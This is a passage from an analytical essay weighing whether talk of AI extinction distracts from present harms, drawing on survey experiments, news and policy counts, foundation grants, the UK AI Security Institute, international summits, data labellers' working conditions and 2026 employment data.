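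The best evidence is about individuals. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in all, which they reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across topics. They also registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

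In Study 1, on 1 February 2024, 3,000 Americans used a five-point scale to rate AI's "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause a given problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that people might be confusing how likely a problem was with how bad it would be. In Study 2, on 21 May, they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons to rate separately, out of ten, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3, on 13 June, they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions.

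The table shows how much difference reading about extinction made, compared with reading nothing. The adjusted P value estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, corrected for the number of hypotheses. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
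| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of ending humanity, but did not generally make them worry less about present harms. In Study 1, the headlines made people worry slightly more about those harms. Participants in Study 3 thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

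The exception is the impact rating in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. The distraction hypothesis predicts such a drop, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not appear in Study 3, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one from each category. The figures for Study 3 imply a 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. If extinction headlines do make Americans take present harms less seriously, the immediate drop is probably no more than about a fifth of a point out of ten. Half the participants in Study 2 were British but none in Study 3 were, so this estimate is less certain for British readers.

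I wouldn't put much weight on the impact scale in any case.

 Participants rated the impact of existential and present harms about equally, which is odd, since human extinction would presumably be worse than biased hiring.

Critics worry that a story about extinction may replace one about a wrongful arrest, because a newspaper has limited space. To test that, researchers would compare people who read about extinction with people who read about present harms, rather than with people who read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had a group for each topic and have published their data, so anyone can make this comparison.

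The ratings also don't show how a foundation would divide a limited budget between the two dangers, because a participant can rate both nine out of ten. Participants saw only five headlines, far fewer than people see over years of news, and they weren't running a ministry or a research fund.

### Searches, news stories and campaign messages

In late 2023, a researcher in AI governance made an early attempt to measure public attention. The researcher, who disclosed being closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics, compared Google searches before and after the spring of 2023, when warnings of extinction were in the news. Searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright rose afterwards, though searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell.

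The rise might only reflect greater interest in AI generally. To allow for this, the researcher built a model in which general interest in AI drives interest in both existential risk and present harms, then estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in present harms. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they normally vary, searches for Emily Bender rose by about 0.4 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for AI ethics by 0.1. The other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

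The model is valid only if nothing else affects both kinds of search at once, and the researcher admitted that something probably does. For example, a Senate hearing where witnesses discuss both extinction and bias would make it look as though interest in one had caused interest in the other. Still, the result for Bender is plausible. Journalists who report a warning of extinction often look for someone who disagrees, and several prominent critics, including Bender, gained Twitter followers unusually fast that spring.

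News coverage of AI's harms has not been mainly about extinction. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language news from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and used GPT-4o to find 12,385 articles that reported some harm from AI. In the American articles, 37 percent mentioned social, economic or environmental harms, 31 percent mentioned deliberate misuse, and 20 percent mentioned discrimination or toxic content. 20 percent also mentioned failures and limitations of AI systems, a category that includes both extinction and chatbots with weak safeguards, so extinction probably featured in well under a fifth of these articles. Right-leaning outlets were more likely to write about extinction, and left-leaning ones about weak safeguards.

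Allaham and his colleagues also compared the news with research papers on AI risk. Researchers paid more attention than journalists to technical failures and less to harms that readers could recognise in their own societies. Misinformation ranked last of the seven categories in the research but higher in the news. If talk of extinction is drawing attention away from present harms, it may be doing so in academic research rather than in the news.

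These shares can't show what journalists would have written if nobody had mentioned extinction. The sample also omits most paywalled articles and treats nearly three years as a single period. A monthly count would be more useful because it would show whether stories about discrimination became rarer after the warnings of spring 2023.

Some campaigners who take extinction seriously have concluded that the public isn't listening. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most power to mobilise, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. In polls, around 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but few seem to look into it. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement, and searches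 for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots.

Trippenbach and colleagues therefore advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children to win rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Talk of present harms would then build support for preventing extinction, which is the reverse of the distraction hypothesis. However, their test measured which messages persuade people, not whether one message makes people forget another.

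Lennard's own example also fits her argument poorly. She finds it suspicious that the executives issued their warnings just as Americans of all parties were turning against data centres and New York was banning AI from classrooms. The timing may be suspicious, but by then people had been hearing about extinction for more than three years and had still organised against data centres near them.

### Grants and laws

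The institutional claim has many supporters and little direct evidence. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) describe a "visibility gap" between real harms and speculative ones. They blame it partly on the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the G7's talks about AI, which they think focused too much on catastrophe and narrow technical ideas of safety. They reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms into 14 categories, from discrimination to damage to the environment. The review is good evidence that researchers already knew a great deal about present harms, but it doesn't show why governments neglected them, if they did.

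Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) point out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. They also note that the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement she was echoing, helped to draft a Californian bill that would have made companies test their largest models for catastrophic dangers. These cases show that people worried about extinction had access to power. But in 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed the bill while signing others against deepfakes, a present harm, and a year later he approved only a milder law on catastrophic risk.

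Bareis and colleagues are less convincing when they say that Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy. Andreessen calls people who worry about that risk a cult, and Vance has openly scorned AI safety.

Swoboda and colleagues tried to state the argument precisely enough to test. In their version, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn the conversation to the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it has happened, whether such talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

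They find most of the links weak. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that, and probably explains much of the worry about extinction too. They accept that there may be some trade-off. Cleaning offensive material out of training data, for example, may reduce bias without helping to prevent a catastrophe, so a regulator with only one team has to choose. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against existential risk. A more serious weakness is that they rely heavily on one researcher for the 2023 search data and a few examples of grants and laws.

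Grants provide some concrete evidence. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after the wave of warnings about extinction. It gave Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say over what period.

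So critics of the extinction story were not running out of money in 2023. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, and these grants may have been in preparation before the warnings. We also don't know whether they would have been larger if nobody had talked about extinction. Interest in AI was growing so fast that funding for work on present harms could have risen even if talk of extinction reduced it.

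Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used an AI model's ratings of 684 federal laws, bills, orders and other documents from January 2020 to January 2026 to see which of 24 risks they covered. Security and reliability got a lot of attention, but environmental damage and the devaluing of human work got very little, usually a sentence or two when they came up at all.

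It is not obvious that concern about extinction drew attention away from the harms at the bottom of the list, although the list at first seems to fit the critics' prediction. In a wider count of about a thousand documents, MIT researchers found that AI escaping human control was not among the five most common subjects. Four of the five were hacking, unreliable software, privacy and lack of transparency, all of which are problems now. The fifth was "governance failure", but readers should ignore that result, according to the notes to MIT's *AI Governance Map*, because the model had misunderstood the category.

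Both counts also leave out most general laws. An employer who uses software to discriminate may be breaking a civil rights law that never mentions AI, so a harm can be illegal even if few AI documents cover it.

### An institute and four summits

The clearest case of an institution dropping a present harm is Britain's AI Safety Institute. When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set it up in 2023, he said it would study "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, as The Independent reported. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute, and his department said in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

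Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the staff had always had, which is hard to reconcile with what Sunak had said. Kyle also said his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, such as a competition for ways to reduce it. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the change matched what the public expected of such a body.

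This looks like distraction, but its cause is less clear. The institute's new priorities were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and the last two are present harms by any definition. Kyle did mention that danger might come from the models themselves, but he gave this much less space than crime and national security. A critic would have to show that fear of extinction led him to drop the work on bias, and that the other programmes did not make up for the loss.

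The agenda of the international AI summits changed after the first, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, three of the four discussions of risk concerned subjects connected with existential risk, and one concerned democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. That division of labour is reasonable if they then do the work. The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, got safety commitments from 16 companies but also put innovation on the agenda, as *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) recounts.

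France named the third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists its five workstreams, which included the labour market and public goods as well as safety. Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity.

By February 2026, when India held the fourth summit in New Delhi, the main subject was how to spread AI as widely as possible. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes an event with 300,000 visitors that was closer to a trade show than a policy conference. Governments signed a declaration that praised the "unprecedented potential" of large-scale AI adoption. The declaration also mentioned risks, but in Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute dismissed it as "generic voluntary promises"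 that had the industry's approval.

Extinction and present harms both seem to get more attention when governments are willing to regulate AI. If talk of extinction had been keeping present harms off the agenda, those harms should have gained attention as that talk faded. They gained slightly at the Paris summit, where the labour market got its own workstream, but in New Delhi the attention that had gone to extinction went mostly to growth. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with catastrophic risks as well as bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". President Trump revoked the whole order, including the parts on present harms.

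This is only one series of summits, and an American election fell in the middle of it. Critics can also reasonably reply that governments were unusually willing to act in 2023 and spent part of that brief period discussing extinction at Bletchley Park. By the time governments lost interest in extinction, they had also lost interest in regulation. On this view, the damage was a missed opportunity, which wouldn't show up in the agendas of later summits.

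### Whether the attention would be misplaced

Calling something a distraction assumes that it deserves less attention than it gets. People wouldn't call a fire alarm a distraction from work if the building were on fire. Huw Price, a philosopher who helped found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes this objection to the *Nature* editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, and argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

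Price illustrates this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers had aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the real figure was about one in 100. Price suggests that the limit for a danger to the whole species should be at least as strict as the one for airliners, which have roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. He says *Nature*'s editors could not possibly have known that the risk from AI was that low.

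Price is right that the editorial had no grounds for such confidence. But his principle is a test of which risks to take seriously, and is little help in dividing a budget among those that pass. A danger may be too large to ignore and still get too much money, if nobody yet knows how to spend it usefully. Work on present harms has the advantage that people can often see whether it has succeeded. For instance, a police force that stops using faulty face recognition will stop arresting people because of the software's errors.

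People who think AI can't cause extinction will see any time spent on the risk as wasted, while those who put the chance at one in ten will think it gets far too little attention, even if addressing it draws some attention away from present harms. They disagree about how likely the disaster is and what anyone can do to prevent it, so more data about who reads or funds what won't settle the matter.

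### How to test the institutional claim

Researchers have tested fairly well whether talk of extinction distracts individuals from present harms, but they have only indirect evidence about its effect on public attention. Evidence could still settle whether such talk makes institutions do less about those harms, but nobody has tested this in a way that separates cause from coincidence.

Researchers could test for distraction with an experiment on legislators. They would offer each legislator's office a briefing, chosen at random, on extinction by AI, present harms from AI, or something unrelated such as water policy. Over the next two years they would count the bills each legislator sponsored on bias, surveillance and working conditions. If the legislators briefed on extinction sponsored fewer of these bills than those briefed on water policy, that would be strong evidence of distraction.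 If they sponsored more, talk of extinction would seem to interest people in AI as a whole.

Funding would be harder to study, because no foundation will let researchers set its priorities at random. Researchers could instead compare foundations that took up existential risk with similar ones that didn't, and see whether grants for present harms fell in the first group relative to the second. They would also need to find out where the new money came from. A programmer who gave a fortune to research on extinction might otherwise have given it to a campaign against biased software, but he might also have bought malaria nets or kept the money.

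Records from the British institute would allow a smaller test without an experiment. The government could publish how many of the institute's staff worked on bias before February 2025, what those staff have done since, and how much the other programmes have spent on bias.

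## What the story leaves out about work

Critics say the AGI story obscures present harms, including bad working conditions. They argue that talk of an autonomous mind hides the people who label data, rate answers and filter out disturbing material. They also argue that predictions of total automation weaken workers now, whether or not any machine can replace them. Payslips and interviews can support the claim about hidden workers, but the claim about predictions depends on what employers and employees believe, which is much harder to observe.

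### The people who train a chatbot

Some data workers, called labellers, sort examples into categories, for instance by marking a passage as hate speech, so that a program can learn to recognise similar ones. Others, called raters, compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second program to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well. A third group, moderators, check users' posts or a model's output and remove whatever breaks the rules.

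The best-known account of this work is *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), a TIME investigation for which the journalist Billy Perrigo read hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviewed four workers. OpenAI's GPT-3 was trained on hundreds of billions of words from the internet and tended to repeat the violent and racist language it found there. There was too much text for people to clean by hand, so OpenAI decided to build a detector for such language. From November 2021 it sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing firm with staff in Kenya. About three dozen people, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, read and labelled the passages. OpenAI trained the detector on their labels and built it into ChatGPT to catch such material before users saw it.

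Three of the workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. That leaves two to four minutes for each, and some passages ran to well over 1,000 words. Sama put the number at 70 per shift. One labeller asked OpenAI's researchers how to classify a story in which consent was ambiguous, and the documents record no reply.

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Junior labellers earned between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, and the people who checked their labels earned up to $2. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52, presumably before tax. Sama said its workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74, and that the $12.50 also covered offices, benefits and team leaders.

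All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. They described counselling as rare and unhelpful, while Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that pay and counselling were Sama's responsibility. Four accounts can't establish what all three dozen workers experienced, but payslips support what the four said about pay, and Sama disputes the amounts more than their overall account.

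Sama ended the contracts eight months early, after OpenAI asked it to collect images, including some illegal kinds. OpenAI called this a miscommunication. Most of the labellers moved to other work and lost their $70 monthly bonus for explicit content, while others lost their jobs. One recalled telling managers that the work "was a way to provide for our families".

### Workers who investigate their own workplaces

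Much of the newer evidence comes from the workers themselves. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, data workers choose the questions, interview their colleagues and publish the results as reports, films or comics. The project has published inquiries by 19 workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany, and later added contributions from other countries. According to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, the project's funders include Gebru and Hanna's institute, DAIR. The critics therefore have a stake in the project, and workers with grievances are probably more likely to join it. We can't infer from the inquiries what the average data worker earns or feels, but they do document particular practices.

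Mophat Okinyi reports that the labelling platform Remotasks shut down thousands of workers' accounts in African countries in March 2024. Alexis Chávez describes how Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, pays some Latin American workers in gift cards, which makes them more dependent on the company. Roukaya al-Hammada's "If I Had Another Job, I Would Not Accept Data Annotation Tasks" is about Syrian refugees who label data in Lebanon. James Oyange examines requests for workers to supply pictures of their own bodies. A comic by two workers in France shows people employed through Scale AI playing the part of a chatbot.

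Some of these workers have organised. TIME profiled Richard Mathenge, who spent months classifying toxic text for ChatGPT at Sama and has since made a documentary for the inquiry, about the founding of the African Content Moderators Union in Nairobi. The Columbia Journalism Review credits Perrigo's earlier reporting on Sama's Facebook moderators with leading to a lawsuit in Kenya and a successful vote to unionise. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that the moderators could sue Facebook's parent company, Meta, in Kenya. That December The Guardian reported that a Nairobi psychiatrist had diagnosed more than 140 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder, in evidence for the case. Kenyan labellers have also formed a Data Labelers Association, and in September 2025 the Data Workers' Inquiry (2025) helped organise an assembly in Berlin for data workers from several countries.

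### Whether the AGI story hides them

The Partnership on AI, a coalition that includes OpenAI, has suggested that poor conditions may result from "efforts to hide AI's dependence on this large labor force". When Perrigo asked OpenAI about the Kenyan labellers, a spokesperson replied that its mission was "to ensure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". This is a good example of what the critics complain about, because a future benefit to everyone doesn't answer a question about workers' wages.

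But companies can hide such workers without the AGI story. Sama's moderators watched videos of executions and child abuse for Facebook for as little as $1.50 an hour, and Facebook was selling advertisements, not AGI. Outsourcing explains most of the concealment in both cases. A company that hires people through a contractor doesn't have to name them, and each firm can refer questions about the workers' treatment to the other. The AGI story may make the public less curious about who does the work, but clothing companies kept customers incurious about factories for decades without such a story.

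The hidden labour also doesn't show that the machine is a fake. A chess player who learned from human coaches still wins her own games. If people secretly write a chatbot's replies, the seller is deceiving customers about what the software can do. But if people label examples for a detector that then works by itself, the software's ability is real. The labellers' complaint is that they got very little for their part in it, and that complaint would be just as valid if the software became a superintelligence.

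### A threat that works if people believe it

Predictions of automation could weaken workers through ordinary bargaining. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer-service agent wants to ask for $3,000 more a year, and that she would lose $20,000 in wages if her employer replaced her with software instead. If she puts the chance of that at 5 percent, asking is worth $1,850 on average:

0.95 × $3,000 − 0.05 × $20,000 = $1,850

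Then she reads a forecast that makes her raise the chance to 20 percent:

0.80 × $3,000 − 0.20 × $20,000 = −$1,600

She now does better by keeping quiet. This doesn't depend on what the software can actually do, so a false forecast would keep her quiet as effectively as a true one, at least until she stopped believing it.

Such forecasts are common. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reports on three levels of disruption to American employment that Anthropic had outlined. Andreessen's remark about crashing wages is another example. A nervous employee can take these forecasts as a warning even if neither the company nor the investor means to frighten anyone.

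Employers can also use AI to explain decisions they made for other reasons. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French Treasury, finds the first redundancies attributable to AI mainly in finance and IT, but adds that firms sometimes use AI as an excuse. This excuse is attractive because investors would rather hear that a company has automated its work than that it has lost customers.

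The Swedish payments company Klarna overstated what its software could do. In February 2024 it said that a chatbot built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service, and that Klarna was recruiting people again. Klarna was preparing to sell shares to the public during this period, so it had a reason to impress investors. In a report for the Data Workers' Inquiry, Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan says that TikTok similarly replaced safety staff in London with inadequate automated systems.

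Fear of automation doesn't always make workers quieter. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, after the studios offered only annual meetings to discuss the technology. Their union won a contract that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI or treating AI-generated text as source material to reduce a writer's pay or credit. Studios must also tell writers when they give them AI-generated material. The writers won these terms without anyone settling whether AI could write a good film. But they had a strong union and skills the studios needed immediately, which most labellers and call-centre agents lack.

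If predictions are weakening workers, pay might suffer before jobs do. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, reports this pattern. It compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. In the occupations most exposed to AI, real wage growth declined by 6.7 percent after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok estimate a loss of $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, and think firms are capturing the gains from AI by holding down pay.

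The result fits the critics' claim, but it would also fit if AI made some jobs easier, so that more people could do them and employers could pay less. The largest decline, 24.3 percent, was among service workers, and top earners showed no significant effect, which is odd if the cause is a technology used mostly in offices. Pay for the lowest-paid Americans had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, and some of the decline may be the end of that rise. Isolating the effect of predictions would require comparing the pay requested by workers who heard different forecasts about the same software.

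### The employment figures of 2026

The most detailed study of jobs, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for millions of Americans. It found no sign of widespread job losses up to June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

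The 19 percent is the gap in young people's employment between the more exposed occupations and the others, not a fall in employment. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, their employment had dropped by about 11 percent in the first group and risen by about 10 percent in the second. For every 100 jobs at the start, there were 89 in the first group and 110 in the second, and 89 is 19 percent less than 110. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier, and employers seem to be creating it by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them.

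Iscenko and Millet (2026), writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, doubt that AI is responsible. Vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release, and fell sharply for the rest of the year. They argue that employers stopped hiring first, and employment fell later as people left and nobody replaced them.

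This explains the start of the decline better than its continuation. In a summary of their revised paper, *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues point out that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. It remains when they leave out technology firms, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people use it more as an assistant, employment is flat or rising. But the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and depends on the method used once they allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring. They describe the gap without claiming to prove that AI causes it. I think AI probably explains some of it, but nobody can yet say how much.

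Estimates for office work as a whole depend heavily on the baseline. A November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and the nonprofit RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005 to 2019 trend would predict. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* used a slightly different set of jobs and the 2015 to 2019 trend, and found a shortfall twice as large. That trend rises faster because it leaves out the 2008 recession. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) gives a less disputable count. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs. According to the report, higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom may be partly responsible.

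RAISE US's partners in retraining workers include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to Boak (2026) in *AI is plowing through the workplace*. These ties could bias a report on jobs in either direction, because AI companies benefit when people think their products are powerful but suffer when people blame them for unemployment.

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported for the Banque de France in October, in *Generative AI*, that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts are ending too, and total employment at firms that use AI heavily doesn't differ significantly from employment elsewhere. Statistics Canada is more sceptical still, according to MoneySense's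 *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, as it would in a general hiring slump.

### An awkward result for both sides

These figures pose a problem for critics who call AI mostly hype and also say that it threatens workers. If AI is displacing people, that supports the worry about labour but weakens the claim that the technology can't do much. If it isn't, the charge of hype is more plausible, but the harm to workers has to come from something other than displacement.

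Critics can partly answer this objection by saying that employers act on beliefs. A manager who expects AI to do a junior's work next year may decide not to hire one now, and that job is lost even if the software falls short. A survey of about 7,000 French firms offers some support for this. Genre and Parpais (2026) found that only 31 percent of the firms using generative AI had already seen productivity gains, yet firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

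If belief were the whole explanation, though, firms that cut staff should find that the work isn't getting done, as Klarna did. But in computer programming, employment has fallen over the past two years in both France and the United States while the value the sector produces has risen, according to INSEE (2026), the French statistics office. Programmers were in great demand just after the pandemic, so AI may not be the only cause. Still, fewer people appear to be producing more, which is hard to reconcile with a product that only seems to work.

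The evidence from France is also a problem for people who predict total automation. Two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI by early 2026, and the heaviest users still employ about as many people as other firms. Believers can answer that organisations take years to change. That is probably true, but Narayanan and Kapoor give the same reason for calling AI a normal technology. Genre and Parpais also don't find firms planning for Andreessen's "consumer cornucopia". The firms in their survey don't expect their selling prices to fall significantly, and seem to expect to keep any money AI saves them.

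Even clear evidence that AI was displacing workers would not show that AGI was close. Spreadsheets took over much of bookkeepers' arithmetic, but that didn't mean they would soon do all other work. The 2026 figures cover young people in certain office jobs, while a forecast about all work needs evidence about what the machines can't yet do.

### Who counts as an expert on a job

The AI Now Institute's argument about labour avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on how good the machines are. The institute says that stories about AGI transforming work treat workers as subjects of the change, or even as "collateral damage", when they should be participants and experts in how it happens. It says these stories also make engineers authorities on fields they have never worked in. Its example is a paper in *Nature* that credited an automated laboratory with discovering more than forty new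 materials. Two materials chemists then found systematic errors in the work.

By the same reasoning, a nurse should have a say in whether software monitors her patients, since she knows which alarms people ignore and what is missing from a chart. Knowing a job well doesn't tell anyone how quickly AI will improve, and people may underestimate a technology that threatens their livelihoods. But most decisions about AI at work don't require a forecast. A hospital has to decide who checks the software's output and who is responsible for its mistakes, and the screenwriters' contract shows that workers can negotiate useful rules on such matters.

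The payroll data partly support AI Now. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues distinguish between textbook knowledge, which people can write down and teach, and knowledge that comes only with practice. Employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge and risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely on practice. So at present, employers seem to value what their experienced staff know beyond written procedures.

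Those staff mostly learned it by starting in junior jobs. Irwin and Brown report that in the year to June 2026, the share of vacancies open to beginners was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in industries where AI use is widespread, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole. A firm that saves money this year by not hiring trainees may be short of experienced people in ten years, and the employees who used to train beginners are well placed to warn it.

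## Whose power the AGI story serves

The AI Now Institute's complaint about engineers who act as experts on other people's jobs is part of a larger argument about power. The institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because people who invoke it can put it ahead of any other goal without saying exactly what it will do. Earlier enthusiasts for technical fixes had to explain how their invention would solve the problem, whereas people who promise AGI can say that the AGI will work out how.

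The institute doesn't number its points, but they add up to a mechanism with four parts:

1. AGI would cure diseases and solve climate change, so whatever it costs now seems worth paying.
2. It always seems close, so investors keep paying for enormous data centres, which only a few companies can build.
3. If one company or country doesn't build it, another will, so there seems to be no point in stopping.
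4. Governments therefore put off regulating the AI that already exists, and help their own companies to win.

The institute says governments have an excuse "to sit on their hands", but it also calls the American government the industry's "chief enabler" under both Biden and Trump. These claims are compatible if officials regulate the industry very little and promote it a great deal. Biden did some of both, signing a long order on AI safety in 2023 and, a week before leaving office, another that offered federal land for giant data centres, as the online law journal Just Security points out.

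One of the institute's own examples suggests that the mechanism can work without AGI. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which promised broad advances in machine intelligence and new military capabilities. Officials worried that Japan would achieve these first. The institute says everyone now regards the programme as a failure, which is a bit harsh, since the programme funded early self-driving vehicles and parallel computers. But its backers got the money long before "AGI" was a common term. Fear of a rival country may explain much of today's spending too.

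The institute also blames warnings of existential risk for encouraging both an arms race with China and American controls on exports of advanced chips. The industry has no single interest for the AGI story to serve, since these controls help American AI developers but cost Nvidia sales in China. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, has called the controls a failure.

### Making AGI sound inevitable

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, concentrates on the claim that nobody can stop AGI. His essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in Noema magazine in December 2025, calls the prophecy "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". By warning about AGI while building it, executives present themselves as its only responsible guardians. O'Sullivan interprets their claim that nobody can stop progress as a claim that nobody can stop them.

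He points out that people have predicted human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-twentieth century. He thinks this moving date suits companies well because it is near enough to justify huge investments but far enough away that they don't yet have to answer for the prediction. But I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge made similar forecasts with no AI company to promote, so the habit must have other causes too. Some executives also no longer place AGI in the future. After Brockman and Huang announced in September 2026 that AGI was here, companies could no longer raise money by saying it was coming, though they could still promise superintelligence.

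O'Sullivan's strongest example is the attempt by OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Employees whom the company had recruited with talk of saving humanity threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within days. O'Sullivan concludes that the episode was all about profit. It does show that a board appealing to its mission could not hold out against investors and staff. But the board could dismiss Altman only because OpenAI's founders had put a nonprofit in charge, partly out of concern about what AGI might do. The AGI story had therefore led to a real check on the company, although that check failed. Some employees may also have sided with Altman because the board explained its decision so badly.

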